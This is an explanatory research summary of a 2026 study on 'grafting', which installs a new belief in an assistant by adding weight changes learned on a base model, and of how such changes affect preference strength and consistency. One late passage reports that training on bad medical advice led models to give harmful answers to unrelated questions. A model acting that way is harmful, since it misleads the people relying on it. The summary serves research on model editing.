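A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, studied how to give a finished assistant a new belief without damaging it. The usual shortcut is to train the assistant on invented documents that treat the belief as true. They instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its weights changed, and added the same change to the assistant's weights. They call this grafting:

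grafted model = assistant + (base model after the documents − base model)

To measure the damage to preferences, they fitted Thurstone utilities to choices among 500 items and calculated

μ-decisiveness = average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1|

This is decisiveness on a different scale, calculated from P, the fitted probability of choosing x over y. Scores are multiplied by 100, so they run from 0 for coin flips to 100 for certainty. If the model's preference were equally strong for every pair, a score of 65 would mean that it chose the preferred item about 83% of the time, and a score of 33 about 67%.

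| Model | Unmodified assistant | Assistant trained on the documents | Grafted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Grafting installed the beliefs about as strongly as direct training in the Qwen and Llama models and preserved more of the preferences. In OLMo-3-32B, whose developers released many checkpoints, Nutter and colleagues also transferred weight changes learned after post-training had begun. Adding these changes to the final assistant lowered its score from 61.3 to between 31.9 and 44.2, whereas adding the change learned before post-training gave a score of 63.4.

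μ-decisiveness measures how confident the fitted choices are, though Nutter and colleagues treat it as a measure of preference coherence. A model that became indifferent between most items would score lower without contradicting itself, so the score can't separate weaker preferences from noisier ones. Separate evidence that narrow training causes contradictions comes from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), which measured how many positions models took when they answered the same question repeatedly. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question. The narrowly trained models were less consistent, but the two least consistent had also become much worse at school mathematics, so general damage to the models may be part of the cause.

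The scores also suggest that much of the strength of preferences comes from post-training. Nutter and colleagues briefly post-trained a base version of Qwen3-14B on 200,000 examples, and it scored 18, compared with 65.3 for the developer's assistant. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they had first trained the base model on some extra general text.

### The base model as a reference

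These studies support using a base model as the reference distribution for some purposes, but not for a forced choice with numbered answers. Liu and colleagues didn't interpret their three base models' answers as preferences, because the models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, whatever the topic.

Using such answers as a reference can create a departure even when the assistant has no preference. Suppose a base model gives the first of two options a probability of 0.95, and an indifferent assistant gives each option 0.5. The second option then has a log ratio of 2.3. Averaging the log ratios over both orders of the options removes this effect if the position bias stays the same, but any small lean in the base model is then hard to measure accurately.

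Wording the question as text for the model to continue is safer, as Parikh did with "I'd pick" when tracing models' brand picks. Researchers can also use a checkpoint that has learned the answer format but not the preference under study. After a first stage of training on balanced opinions, most of Liu and colleagues' models answered with valid option numbers and sided with the two groups about equally. Comparing later versions with such a checkpoint, rather than with the base model, isolates the effect of later training much better.

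Grafting provides some support for treating post-training as a separate change that researchers can measure against the base model, since weight changes learned before post-training still work when added afterwards. But the two sets of changes don't always combine well. Nutter and colleagues also trained Qwen on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Direct training produced such answers 15.0% of the time, while grafting produced them 0.13% of the time and needed three times the weight change to reach a similar rate. The same training data can therefore affect a base model and an assistant very differently, so measuring how post-training changed one base model doesn't show how the same data would have changed a different starting model.
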